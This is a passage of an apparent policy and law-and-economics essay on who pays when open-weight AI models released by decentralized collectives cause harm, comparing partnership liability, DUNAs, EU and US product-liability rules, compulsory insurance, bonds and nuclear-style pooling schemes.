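The claim in *Samuels v. Lido DAO* concerned the sale of unregistered securities. In November 2024, the court kept the investment firms Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly in the case as possible partners. It dismissed the claim against Robot Ventures, the investor that the complaint had not linked to governance.

The bZx and Lido rulings were both preliminary, and neither judge ordered any token-holder to pay. The alleged partners in both cases also included a group of wealthy investors, which an AI collective might lack.

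A partnership is a business that two or more people carry on together for profit, so contributors who earned tokens by training Covenant-72B come closer to being partners than volunteers who build a model as a public service. In California, members of a non-profit association do not owe its debts merely because they are members. The partnership argument is therefore weakest against unpaid volunteer groups, which may also have the least money of their own.

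### Legal forms that protect members

A collective can avoid the risk of being treated as a partnership by choosing a legal form that protects its members. In 2024, Wyoming created one for blockchain groups called the decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association, or DUNA. A DUNA can own property, make contracts and appear in court under its own name, and its members do not owe its debts merely because they are members. It must have at least 100 members and a non-profit purpose. It may pay members reasonable amounts for their work but may not distribute profits to them. Token-holders of Uniswap, a large blockchain trading project, voted to adopt this form in 2025.

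A DUNA must have a minimum number of members, and the 70 or more accounts that trained Covenant-72B might have been too few unless other token-holders had joined. An ordinary limited liability company has no such minimum and protects its owners in much the same way.

A DUNA gives victims a defendant they can name and sue, but it removes their claim on the members' savings. Wyoming does not require a DUNA to hold a minimum amount of assets, so one with $1 million is as judgment-proof as an informal group with $1 million.

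Neither a DUNA nor a company shields people from liability for their own carelessness, and this gap in the protection matters a great deal for deterrence. If a lead developer decided to skip the safety test, the families could sue that person directly. Ordinary contributors are still protected, because they do not owe the group's debts and it is hard to show that any one of them was careless.

### What a creditor can take

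People who are personally liable may still lose much less than they own. Gilles (2006), in *The Judgment-Proof Society*, argues that laws protecting income and property, not poverty, make most Americans judgment-proof. The main protections cover income, homes, trusts and retirement funds, and bankruptcy can cancel any remaining debt.

Suppose a contributor in Texas owns $1 million: a $600,000 house, $350,000 in an employer's retirement plan, and $50,000 in savings and tokens. Texas generally protects a family's home from tort creditors whatever its value, and federal law protects the retirement plan, so the families could collect about $50,000. Even if they successfully sued all 70 contributors and each had the same assets, the families would recover $3.5 million of a $100 million loss. In Shavell's model, only the assets a court can take give an injurer a reason to be careful, so this contributor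 would be as careful as someone who owned $50,000.

Bankruptcy also protects much of what the contributor earns later, because it can cancel a debt for negligence, although not one for wilful and malicious injury. Some defendants move their property out of reach before a court rules. Gilles quotes the bankruptcy scholar Lynn LoPucki, who thought that most individuals and businesses were already judgment-proof or could become so between the start of a lawsuit and the judgment. Courts can reverse transfers meant to cheat creditors, but somebody has to find the property first. Tokens in a private digital wallet are hard to trace to a person and hard to seize without the owner's password.

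Suing can cost too much to be worthwhile even when the defendant has money that could be collected. By Gilles's rule of thumb, an American lawyer working for a share of the winnings will take a case only if the amount at stake is at least three times the expected cost of litigation and collection. If tracing and suing the contributor in Texas cost $30,000, the lawyer would want at least $90,000 in collectible assets. Suing contributors abroad would usually cost more, since a foreign court would have to enforce the judgment. A lawyer would probably sue only the few members who were both identifiable and rich.

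Some evidence suggests that people with property do feel threatened by lawsuits. Gilles observes that they ordinarily carry significant liability insurance, especially if they own a home. A homeowner's policy might cover the carelessness of a hobbyist who helped build a model. But these policies usually exclude business activities, and an insurer could argue that training models for tokens is a business.

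### How personal liability changes who takes part

Suppose courts overcame all these obstacles and made every contributor liable for the whole loss. Two contributors, one with $400,000 in collectible assets and the other with $5,000, are each offered $2,000 in tokens to join a training run. The model has the same 2 per cent chance of causing a $100 million disaster as before. The first contributor expects to lose $8,000 and declines, while the second expects to lose $100 and joins.

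Neither has much reason to work more carefully, because a single contributor can do little to make the model safer except persuade the core team to test it. Personal liability therefore affects who contributes more than how carefully they work.

When some wealthy members leave, they can also push others out. In a partnership of ten members with $400,000 each and sixty with nothing, a $2 million debt would cost each of the ten $200,000. If five of the ten had already left, the other five would lose everything they had. People who expect this will leave early, and the group's ability to pay will shrink as they go.

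Contributors could also protect valuable processors from creditors by renting them instead of owning them, or by putting them into a separate company. Liability would then change who owns the equipment used for training without making the model any safer.

Driving contributors away through liability may sometimes be desirable. Developers who cannot pay damages release too many risky models, and a collective that lost its wealthier contributors might lack the computing power to finish a risky model. But liability would drive wealthy contributors away from every project, including those whose models are safe, and leave the contributors with the least to lose.

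### Whether a few solvent members are enough

Defenders of ordinary tort law can reply that it does not need to reach most contributors. The core team decides whether to run the test and whether to publish the weights, so it is enough for its members to have something to lose. These members are also easier to identify than the people who rent out processors, and no type of legal entity protects them from claims over their own negligence.

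How much they would need to own depends on the cost of the precaution. The $25 million threshold for negligence in the earlier example was based on a $0.5 million test and a 2 per cent chance of disaster. If due care instead meant spending $20,000 to run existing safety tests and fix whatever they revealed, a core team with more than $1 million in collectible assets would comply, because skipping this work would cost it more than $20,000 in expected damages.

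The causation defence would double this threshold to $2 million if the cheaper precautions prevented only half of the disasters. A few successful engineers or a small company could still meet that threshold.

The reply is therefore strongest for cheap precautions, and it depends on what courts demand. If a court treated only the full $0.5 million programme as due care, a team with $2 million would gain no legal protection from doing the $20,000 version. It would do the cheaper work only if this reduced its own expected payment by more than $20,000, which would require cutting the chance of disaster by at least one percentage point. A poor developer may therefore take less care under a demanding standard than under a modest one.

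Ordinary tort law also gives core members a reason to hide their identities. Publishing under their own names puts their savings at risk, but they may never face a claim if they use pseudonyms and pay for their computers with crypto tokens. The members with the most savings gain the most from anonymity, and they are also the ones most able to compensate victims.

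## The view that free releases should be exempt and commercial users should pay

Ordinary tort law treats a developer that gives a model away like one that sells it. A seller collects part of the model's value to its users and can use that income to pay damages, but a developer that publishes its weights for free collects very little. Supporters of this view would therefore exempt free releases and make the businesses that profit from the models pay for the harm.

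### Bearing the harm without collecting the benefit

Suppose a tested release is worth $5 million to the world, but the collective receives only $0.1 million of that, as reputation, tokens or satisfaction. As in the earlier example, testing and expected harm cost $1.5 million, so the world would gain $3.5 million from the release. But if the collective had to bear the whole $1.5 million, it would lose $1.4 million by releasing the model, so it would not release it.

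A negligence rule does not solve the problem, because even a developer that owes no damages has still spent $0.5 million on testing to gain $0.1 million. Choi's reply that generosity does not excuse carelessness may be right as law, but it gives the developer no reason to release this model.

Other businesses can also profit from a free model without paying its developer. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* points out that any company with servers can offer a public model to its customers, and that competition between these hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. Most of the benefit then goes to users.

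Under an exemption, the collective would release the model untested, because it would have no legal reason to spend $0.5 million on precautions. Expected harm would be $2 million, so the world would gain $3 million instead of $3.5 million, which is still far better than no release. But the same exemption would also allow the release of a model worth only $1 million to the world, at a net loss of $1 million. Whether a general exemption does good depends on the value of the typical free model, which nobody has measured well.

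An exemption would hardly affect whether the poorest developers release their models. A collective with $1 million already releases any model that brings it more than $20,000, so it would release this one even without an exemption. Liability would stop this release only if the developer had more than $5 million. An exemption would therefore mostly change the decisions of start-ups, foundations and large firms. It might help a collective recruit, though, since a contributor with $400,000 who feared a claim for the whole loss could join safely.

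Another way to correct the imbalance is to pay developers for the benefits of a free release instead of exempting them from liability for its harms. If a foundation gave the $1 million collective a $0.5 million grant on condition that it tested the model, the collective would be about $10,000 better off than if it released the model untested, because its own expected damages would fall. Expected harm to everyone else would fall by $1 million. The foundation would have to know that the model was worth testing, but the grant would not require weakening anyone's liability.

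### Conditions for a safe harbour

Proposals to protect open models often come with conditions, and they protect against different things. The Manhattan Institute's October 2026 plan, whose subtitle includes "A Safe Harbor for Open Weights", offers protection from antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. Leading AI companies want to work together against security threats, including the copying of their models by Chinese rivals. The plan would let them do so if they committed to releasing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. This might persuade a large company to publish more, but a collective does not need permission to cooperate with companies like OpenAI.

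*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) addresses liability more directly, arguing that uncertain liability is hardest on open developers, who cannot monitor users or cut them off as closed developers can. It proposes that the law permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. If governments need more assurance, they could require developers of the most advanced models to get an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with a government institute, and document why they decided to publish.

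Part of the essay's case, made in August 2025, was that the best models gave criminals only negligible advantages. That claim is harder to defend after the OpenAI model's break-ins of July 2026.

The R Street Institute's *Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate* suggests that Congress shield developers from liability, with more protection for lower-risk models. The developer of a lower-risk model, such as an educational tool, would have broad protection when a third party misuses it. Government agencies would also publish voluntary guidelines, which could include a checklist of tests to run before release. The institute expects more testing for models used in critical infrastructure but opposes a formal approval process.

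Shielding harmless models from liability gives up little deterrence, because there is little harm to deter. But it is hard to decide which models are harmless. Somebody has to test a model before assigning it to a tier, and someone else can make it more dangerous afterwards. The model in the running example presumably would not qualify for the broad shield.

A legislature could instead offer the shield to any developer that tests its model. This would work much like negligence but would state more clearly what counts as due care. The same $25 million threshold would apply, and a developer with less than that would not spend $0.5 million to qualify. Cheaper conditions, such as running existing tests and writing down the reasons for release, could attract poorer groups but would prevent less harm.

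### The European Union's exemption

The EU has already adopted a version of this view. Its Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, makes manufacturers strictly liable when defective products kill or injure people, damage their property or destroy their personal data. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, but it exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

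The directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. (Some summaries give 9 December, the date in the text before a May 2026 correction.) The original release of Covenant-72B is too early to be covered, but a company that builds a new product on it and launches that product in 2027 would be subject to the directive.

#### When a free model is commercial

Software does not qualify for the exemption just because it is free. Under the recitals, the directive's explanatory introduction, a supply is commercial if the supplier charges money, or receives personal data that it uses for more than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Uploading software to an open repository is not commercial in itself, and non-profit organisations usually fall outside the directive, but a business that gives something away as part of a commercial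 activity is still covered. Nvidia would therefore probably struggle to claim the exemption for a model it published to encourage sales of its processors.

Covenant AI would be a harder case. It charged nothing for the weights, but it was a company and rewarded contributors with tokens they could sell. The recitals do not mention tokens. They also describe open-source software as software whose source code is openly shared, so it is debatable whether that description covers a model whose developer publishes the weights but keeps the training code secret.

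#### Who pays for a defective product

Suppose a German company builds a collective's free model into a program that advises nurses on drug doses. The model makes errors, and patients die. The company is liable for the model's defects because the model is part of its product. The collective never placed a product on the market, so it is not liable under the directive.

The families would have to prove a defect and a causal link, but not that the company was careless. If technical complexity made proving either one excessively difficult, the court would have to presume a defect, a causal link or both, depending on which the families showed to be likely. The company could try to rebut the presumption, but it could not use a contract to exclude its liability to the families.

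The company cannot use the directive to recover its money from the collective either. Even when a software component it chose comes from a commercial supplier, the company may have agreed to give up that right and bear the cost itself, provided the supplier is a small enterprise. EU rules define a small enterprise as one with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of at most €10 million.

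If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the product's importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If neither exists, the victim can sue a fulfilment service provider, a business that handles tasks such as storing, packing and dispatching the product. A victim who cannot identify any of these in the EU can ask a distributor to name one, or to name its own supplier. A distributor that fails to answer within a month becomes liable. A similar rule applies to some online marketplaces.

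This order deals with manufacturers that are abroad or impossible to identify, but does much less about those that cannot pay. A distributor that names a manufacturer in Germany has met its obligation, even if the manufacturer is bankrupt. For victims of an insolvent manufacturer, the directive only allows member states to use or create compensation schemes, preferably without public money.

Despite the exemption, someone harmed by a collective's free model can still sue the collective for negligence, because the directive leaves national fault-based claims in place. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in October 2025 after concluding that the EU's legislators would not agree on it (*Trustworthy Agentic AI*, 2026). Claimants therefore have to rely on whatever help national law provides.

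#### National laws

Most victims will need national legislation to use the new rules, because an EU directive does not by itself let one private party sue another. Many governments were late in passing it. In September 2026, Baird (2026) counted three member states that had written the directive into national law and twelve that had draft legislation. Hungary was among the first and adopted its law in December 2025, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* found no known public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain, while France was still consulting and Austria was preparing a draft.

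Until a country writes the directive into national law, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. A family in Spain might therefore have to argue that an AI model is a product, while a family in Hungary could rely on a statute that settles the question.

### American rules that make the seller pay

Some American states shift liability to the seller when a manufacturer cannot pay. Texas generally protects a seller that did not make the defective product, but it removes much of that protection if the manufacturer is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction. In Washington State, a seller takes on the manufacturer's liability if the victim cannot serve legal papers on any solvent manufacturer, or if the court finds it highly probable that the victim could not enforce a judgment against any manufacturer.

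Washington's second test lets the court consider whether the victim could collect a judgment. This suits collectives better than a test of insolvency, because a group with $1 million and no debts is solvent until it loses a $100 million case.

These laws give a shop a reason to avoid goods from manufacturers that may disappear, or to require those manufacturers to carry insurance. They would have a similar effect on a company that sells a device or program containing a collective's model. But they apply only when there is a seller and a product. People who download free weights have not bought anything, and American courts have not settled whether an AI model counts as a product.

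### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would treat AI systems as products. It would also shift liability to deployers, which it defines as people who use or operate an AI system for themselves or for others. However, it does not exempt free releases, so their developers would still face the liability that supporters of this view want to remove.

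A deployer would ordinarily be liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the system, or if it deliberately misused the system and thereby caused the harm. The bill makes an exception when the developer is missing from the case because it is insolvent, outside the court's jurisdiction or otherwise out of reach. The court could then make the deployer pay whatever the developer would have owed. The deployer could claim the money back from the developer, but a collective could repay little.

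The wording is less clear about a collective that appears in court but could not pay a judgment. A deployer stands in for the developer only when the developer is not a party, but the deployer can have the claim against it dismissed only if the developer is able to pay any likely judgment. The deployer would therefore have to stay in the case even though the rule about standing in for the developer does not strictly apply, and a court would have to decide what the deployer owes.

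#### Modified models

Under the bill, a modification is substantial only if it alters the system's design, purpose or use in a way that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated. This definition could cause problems for open models. Covenant-72B's Apache licence, for example, authorises users to modify the model, so a company that removed its safeguards could argue that Covenant AI had authorised the change in advance and that the modification was therefore not substantial.

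That argument might not protect the company from liability. The bill counts fine-tuning, or further training, as part of designing a system, so a court could treat the company as a developer too. But the argument would hurt Covenant AI. The bill exempts a developer from strict liability for harm caused solely by a substantial modification, but the developer could lose this defence if it authorised the change. A permissive licence could therefore leave the original developer more exposed to liability than a restrictive one would.

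#### Developers abroad

A foreign developer would have to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers before making a system available there. The agent would have to be a permanent resident and accept the role in writing. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop a developer without an agent from deploying its systems in the country.

A rule requiring foreign companies to appoint an agent would make it easier to start a case against a company that can be identified. But the agent would not have to guarantee the company's debts, and the rule would be hard to enforce against developers who hide their names.

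### Whether commercial users would make free models safer

Businesses can reduce the risk from a free model by choosing a different one, limiting what it can do inside their product, or monitoring how their customers use it. With open weights, they can also test and retrain their own copies. Supporters of this view are right that a solvent business facing liability has good reason to do these things, whatever the original developer does.

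How much a business will spend depends on how much of the harm would come through its own product. In the running example, if all the harm would come through one company's product, the $0.5 million test would save that company $1 million, so it would pay for the test. If only 40 per cent would, the test would save it $0.4 million, so it would skip the test. The other 60 per cent of the harm would fall on people who have no claim against the company.

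Dividing the model's commercial use among many companies creates a similar problem. If ten companies each account for a tenth of the harm, a company that paid for the $500,000 test alone would save only $100,000. If all ten split the cost, each would pay $50,000 for the same saving. This is easier than organising anonymous contributors, because the companies know one another and can sign contracts, but each would still prefer the other nine to pay.

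Large customers might also influence the collective directly, by refusing to adopt an untested model or by paying the collective to test it before release. Refusing would work only if the collective gained more from adoption than the test costs, and its gain of $0.1 million is less than that. Paying is more promising, although companies would have to commit money before seeing the finished model.

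A company that retrains its own copy of an open model after release protects only its own customers, because the original weights remain online for everyone else. Many businesses that adapt open models are also small, so shifting liability to them may replace one defendant that cannot pay with another.

The view fails most clearly when nobody puts the model into a commercial product, as in the hospital attack. Under the EU directive, the criminal is not a manufacturer, no company has integrated the model into a product, and a non-commercial collective is exempt. In the American states, there is no seller to sue. Under the AI LEAD Act, the criminal is the deployer who would be liable in the collective's place. A private user who causes an accident with a model at home may be easier to find than the criminal, but is unlikely to have $100 million.

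Gomes (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, which matches threats to the measures that could reduce them. Liability gives commercial actors an incentive to be careful but does not address non-commercial misuse. Gomes would add controls in the hardware that runs AI models, and argues against relying on access restrictions alone because these could push users towards less visible channels.

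Making commercial users pay could even worsen the balance between a model's benefits and its harms. If companies switch from the collective's model to a competitor's to avoid liability, the release loses some of its $5 million value to the world, but criminals can still download it.

A narrower form of the view would assign duties according to what each party knows and controls. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, defends this approach by citing a California law that required operating systems to ask for users' ages. Legislators revised it to exempt distributors whose licences let people copy, redistribute and modify the software, since volunteer projects often have no central user accounts where they could ask. Slater objects to making developers of open software monitor and control what others do with it, but does not want to exempt such software from regulation in general.

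On that principle, a collective should not have to monitor what strangers do with its model. But it can test the model before making the weights public, when it knows more about the model than future users do and can still decide not to release it. An exemption that covered careless testing as well as later misuse would remove a duty the collective can perform.

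## The view that no one should release a model without insurance or a bond

A collective can test its model before release, but if it has $1 million, the threat of a lawsuit gives it little reason to do so. Supporters of a third view would require developers to secure a way to pay for harm before they release the weights. Such a rule, called a financial responsibility requirement, bars anyone from an activity unless they have insurance, a bond or a minimum of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, lists driving, banking, construction and the transport of hazardous waste as activities with such rules.

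An asset minimum limits who may release a model, but it does not change how carefully the qualifying developers behave. Requiring insurance or a bond can also make developers more careful, if someone checks their precautions or they have their own money at stake.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance makes a developer pay for a risk through the premium, whether or not a disaster follows. Shavell gives the example of a person with $100,000 who has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 million of harm. Uninsured, this person expects to pay $1,000. With compulsory cover of $500,000, the premium alone is $5,000. Insurance also increases the reward for care if the insurer adjusts the premium to the customer's precautions. Cutting the chance of harm by a tenth of a percentage point then saves the insured person $500, compared with $100 for the uninsured one.

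In the running example, a fair premium for $100 million of cover is $1 million if the developer tests its model and $2 million if it does not. If the insurer can check whether the developer has tested, testing is worthwhile, because it takes $0.5 million worth of the volunteers' time and saves $1 million in premium. A collective with $1 million would have to test anyway to release its model, because it cannot afford the $2 million policy. The insurance requirement therefore works as a licence to release, which the collective can get only by testing.

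If the insurer cannot check whether a developer tested its model, a fully insured developer gains nothing by testing. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. The insurer expects it and charges everyone $2 million, so the collective cannot release its model, even if its volunteers would have tested it out of conscience. Shavell's 1986 paper states in its third proposition that compulsory full insurance leads to efficient care if insurers can observe care, and to no care if they cannot. Whether insurers can observe it for AI models is in dispute.

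The table shows both cases for developers of different sizes under strict liability. Its last column shows an asset minimum of $50 million, above which uninsured developers find testing worthwhile.

| Developer's assets | Full insurance, insurer can check | Full insurance, insurer cannot check | Asset minimum of $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Tests; releases if its gain exceeds $1.5 million | Cannot release | Cannot release |
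| $5 million | Tests; releases if its gain exceeds $1.5 million | Does not test; releases if its gain exceeds $2 million | Cannot release |
| $60 million | Tests; releases if its gain exceeds $1.5 million | Does not test; releases if its gain exceeds $2 million | Tests; releases if its gain exceeds $1.1 million |
| $100 million | Tests; releases if its gain exceeds $1.5 million | Does not test; releases if its gain exceeds $2 million | Tests; releases if its gain exceeds $1.5 million |

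The two richest developers would have tested without any insurance, but a full policy from an insurer that cannot check whether they test would remove their reason to do so. A legislature can avoid most of this damage by letting developers count their own assets towards the required sum, which is the usual rule and the one Shavell analysed in 2005. The developer with $60 million would then buy about $40 million of cover and would still test, because it would have nearly $60 million of its own to lose.

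Even then, paying the premium leaves a developer with slightly less at stake. A developer with $50.2 million would test if uninsured, but buying cover would leave it with less than $50 million, so it would skip the test. In this example, the effect matters only to developers just above the $50 million threshold. It would matter more if premiums were large compared with developers' assets.

#### Who would pay the premium

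An insurance requirement may deter a valuable release even when the collective behind it can afford the premium. The collective in the earlier example gains only $0.1 million from a tested release that is worth $5 million to the world. Complying would cost it $1.5 million in effort and premium, so it would abandon the release.

Shavell notes that a firm may be able to borrow against its future profits to pay a premium. But few lenders would accept volunteers' satisfaction, or the savings of strangers who download a free model, as security, so the people who benefit would have to contribute in some other way. If a foundation or a group of companies gave the collective $1.4 million, the collective would break even and the world would still gain $3.5 million. Sponsors would also have a reason to reject a model worth only $1 million to the world, because testing and insuring it would cost more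 than that, whereas a grant for testing alone does not screen out such models.

The premium could easily be higher than these figures, since insurers also have expenses and charge extra for uncertainty. If those charges added a tenth to the price, the policy for a tested model would cost $1.1 million, and the collective could not buy it without help.

The premium must also cover a long period. Unlike a driver, who can stop driving when the insurance lapses, a collective cannot withdraw its weights, and it may have dissolved by the time they cause harm. An insurer would therefore want full payment before release, and probably an end date for its coverage. Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, sets a similar limit on liability by making frontier developers strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophes within five years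 of releasing weights. It does not require them to hold insurance, a bond or minimum assets.

#### Why insurance depends on liability

An insurer charges for the damages it expects to pay, so the premium depends on what courts would award. Under negligence, a developer that tests its AI model owes nothing, so its fair premium in Shavell's model is zero, compared with $2 million for a developer that does not test. A collective that tests could therefore release its AI model however little money it had, even if the tested model did more harm than good.

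Premiums also fall if victims rarely win their cases. Weil and Arnold (2025), in comments titled *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, criticised a Californian policy report for suggesting that insurance alone would make AI companies bear the costs they cause. They argue that insurance probably will not do this without liability.

The running example supports them. If victims have only a 40 per cent chance of suing successfully, the fair premium under strict liability falls to $0.4 million for a tested model and $0.8 million for an untested one. The collective can now afford either policy. Since testing would save it only $0.4 million in premiums, it would insure and release the model untested, even though the insurer can check its precautions perfectly.

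### Minimum assets

An asset minimum is simpler because nobody has to assess the model. Under strict liability, a minimum just above $50 million would admit only developers that choose to test. It would also exclude every small collective, however careful.

Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars in losses, but is so unlikely to that its expected losses are only about $100,000. An operator willing to pay $100,000 for the risk should be able to run the plant, but a rule requiring $2 million in assets would exclude some of these operators.

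His later paper compares an asset minimum with insurance in a numerical example. An activity has a one in ten chance of causing a loss of 100, and no precaution can change this. Two-thirds of people would gain 5 from it and one-third would gain 15. Since the expected harm is 10, only people who gain 15 should take part. But people who gain 5 will also take part if they own less than 50, because they expect to pay less than 5 in damages. The regulator must set the minimum at 50 to keep them out, which also excludes everyone who would gain 15 but owns less than 50. Compulsory insurance for the full loss costs 10, so people who gain 5 stay out and those who gain 15 can take part if they own at least 10.

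Shavell proves that the best insurance requirement always does better than the best asset minimum if insurers can observe care. If they cannot, either may be better. To show that an asset minimum can do better, he describes a precaution that costs 2.49 and saves a person with assets of 50 2.50. Once that person has paid a substantial premium, the precaution is no longer worth taking. The margin is only 0.01, so the example shows only that this result is possible.

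An asset minimum may also be worse than no requirement. In Shavell's model, a minimum is worth having only if the average gain from the activity is smaller than the expected harm when nobody takes care, which is $2 million in the running example. Like Kim and Koh, he counts only the participants' own gains. If we also count users' gains, and a typical free release is worth $5 million to the world, the best minimum is zero.

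In Shavell's model, each party's assets are fixed and the state can observe them. He notes that if parties could raise more capital, higher minimum asset requirements would keep out fewer useful participants. A collective might find a wealthy sponsor. But it might also show a regulator $50 million on the day of release and distribute the money to its members a month later, or meet the requirement with its own tokens, which could be worthless after a disaster. A regulator would have to prevent both for as long as the weights could cause harm.

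### Bonds

A developer that posts a bond cannot distribute that money to its members after release. Under strict liability, the collective would test its model only if it had at least $50 million at stake. It already has $1 million, so the bond would have to add $49 million.

Keeping $49 million idle in a bond account is expensive. If the money earns five percentage points a year less there than it could elsewhere, the bond costs $2.45 million a year, or about $12 million over five years, to bring about a test that prevents $1 million of expected harm. Under negligence, leaving aside the causation defence, a developer tests if it has $25 million at stake. Requiring the additional $24 million would cost $1.2 million a year, which exceeds the expected harm the test prevents even if the bond lasts only one year.

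If a guarantor provided the $49 million that the collective could not raise on its own, the collective would still lose only its own $1 million after a disaster, so it would have no more reason to test than before. But the guarantor would have $49 million at risk and would want to insist on the test. In this respect a guaranteed bond works much like insurance, and it too depends on whether someone can check the developer's precautions.

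A bond can be far smaller if the developer forfeits it for skipping the test rather than for causing harm. If a regulator inspected every release, a bond of about $0.5 million would make testing worthwhile, because the developer would lose as much by skipping the test as it would spend on doing it. If the regulator inspected half of all releases at random, the bond would have to be about $1 million. The collective could afford either amount and would get its money back after the inspection.

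A bond that a developer forfeits for skipping tests is cheap because an inspector can find a skipped test straight away, while a disaster has only a 2 per cent chance of happening. But the regulator has to decide which tests are worth doing and recognise when a developer has only pretended to do them. The bond also doesn't discourage a developer from releasing a tested model whose remaining harm outweighs its value, since the developer gets its money back.

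### How American nuclear operators share the cost of an accident

Most plans to insure against AI disasters draw on the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 to encourage private investment in nuclear power. The Act caps plant owners' liability for an accident and requires them to provide the money up to that cap in two layers.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (July 2025) describes how the owners of nuclear reactors are insured against accidents. Owners buy $500 million of private insurance for each reactor site. In 2025 the average annual premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million. If an accident causes more than $500 million of damage, the owners of all 95 participating reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. Their contributions could total about $15 billion.

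The two layers come to $15.5 billion. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), a 5 per cent surcharge on the second layer could raise the total to about $16.3 billion, the limit of the industry's liability. Congress would decide whether to provide more if damages exceeded that limit.

Reactor owners pay nothing into the second layer until an accident happens. This works because companies with licensed reactors cannot easily disappear when payment is due. A collective that had to pay for somebody else's disaster could dissolve, and even if it didn't, it could never contribute more than $1 million. Collectives would therefore have to pay in advance.

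If a hundred collectives each paid $1 million into a common fund, it could cover one $100 million disaster. If each collective released one tested model with a 1 per cent chance of causing such a disaster, one disaster would be expected on average. But even if the risks were independent, there would be about a one in four chance of two or more disasters, which the fund could not cover. That chance would be higher if models shared the same flaw. There are also fewer than a hundred such collectives at present.

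*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), recommends preparing a version of the nuclear scheme for AI. It cites a July 2026 sketch by a coalition that included insurers and researchers from AI companies. Private parties would bear roughly the first $500 million of a catastrophe, an industry fund would provide tens of billions more, and the federal government would backstop both. A small collective could not supply the first layer itself. CSIS reports that specialist AI policies cover at most $50 million per customer, so the $100 million policy in the running example may not yet be on sale.

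### Proposals for AI developers

#### Insurance for releasing weights

Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) made an early proposal, in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, that developers carry liability insurance before releasing the weights of frontier models. At the time, European governments were still negotiating the AI Act, and some wanted to exempt open-source models from liability. They thought it was no longer reasonable to hold only the person who modified a model liable, because strangers could so easily remove its safeguards.

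Under their plan, a developer would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes above a set threshold of deaths or economic damage, whoever used the model to cause them. The developer would be liable whether it published the weights deliberately or failed to protect them from thieves. Premiums would initially depend on how much the model could help someone cause a biological disaster. Developers would have a reason to hire good outside evaluators, since a thorough evaluation would reduce the insurer's uncertainty and therefore the premium. A model with no feasible path to catastrophe would cost nothing to insure. Lawmakers could also cap the liability, as in the nuclear scheme.

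A harmless model could therefore remain free to release, which would suit most collectives. But Gopal and colleagues suggest measuring catastrophes against the death toll or economic damage of Covid-19. The hospital attack would probably fall below that threshold, so the insurance they propose would not cover it.

They name no agency that would find collectives and make sure they were insured, but they propose "severe criminal penalties" for developers that release weights without insurance. Shavell lists criminal liability among the remedies for judgment-proof injurers, though he notes that it is costly for society. Prosecutors would still need to identify someone who decided to release the model.

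#### The nuclear model for frontier developers

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, adapts more of the nuclear scheme. Developers of frontier models would have to carry insurance and would have limited, strict and exclusive liability for what Trout calls Critical AI Occurrences, events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. They would owe damages however careful they had been, but only up to a cap, and nobody else would be liable to the victims.

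Bankruptcy already limits what a developer can pay, so a cap on liability may weaken deterrence less than it seems to. Trout would set the cap well above what a developer could pay on its own and use insurance to make the money available. Without a cap, premiums for such uncertain risks could be prohibitive. Trout doubts that raising the cap far above, say, $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects it would only lead them to do less.

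Trout gives another reason for compulsory insurance, which applies even to developers that can pay for the harm they cause. The developers that succeed in a race may be the ones that most underestimate its dangers. A premium makes them pay a definite amount now, rather than rely on their own optimistic guess about a distant disaster. This reason could also apply to a collective if its most enthusiastic members are the least worried.

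Besides setting prices, insurers might fund safety research and inspections. Nuclear insurers formed a pool because the risks were too large for any one of them, and Trout expects AI insurers to do the same. Members of a pool do not compete with each other, so they can share the cost of this work without worrying that a rival will benefit for free.

The plan does not specify who would enrol a collective or what would happen if a collective released a model without insurance. Exclusive liability could also be dangerous when the developer is a collective. A nuclear operator's suppliers can safely be exempt because the operator has insurance. If an uninsured collective caused a catastrophe, the victims would have a claim on $1 million and could not sue anyone else, even a wealthy company that had removed the model's safeguards. A legislature could avoid this by making liability exclusive only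 when the developer is insured.

#### Shared liability among frontier firms

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a frontier firm caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the other frontier firms would pay the rest, in proportion to how risky each of them was. The proposal is modeled on the American system of state guaranty associations, through which insurers cover the obligations of insolvent members.

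This could create moral hazard, since a firm might take more risks if its rivals would pay. Friedman's main answer is that rivals should pay only after the responsible firm has run out of money. The firms would also have a reason to watch each other, share safety tools and agree on outside audits. Friedman accepts that none of this would work if courts rarely found AI firms liable.

Friedman's plan covers frontier firms, so it would not include a collective, and victims of an uninsured release would gain nothing from it. If a legislature extended the plan to collectives, the collective would still lose at most $1 million, so its own incentive to test would not change. But testing would save the other firms $990,000 in expected payments, nearly twice the cost of the test. Those firms would have good reason to pay for the test together, and an industry association could collect the money so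 that no firm relied on the others to pay.

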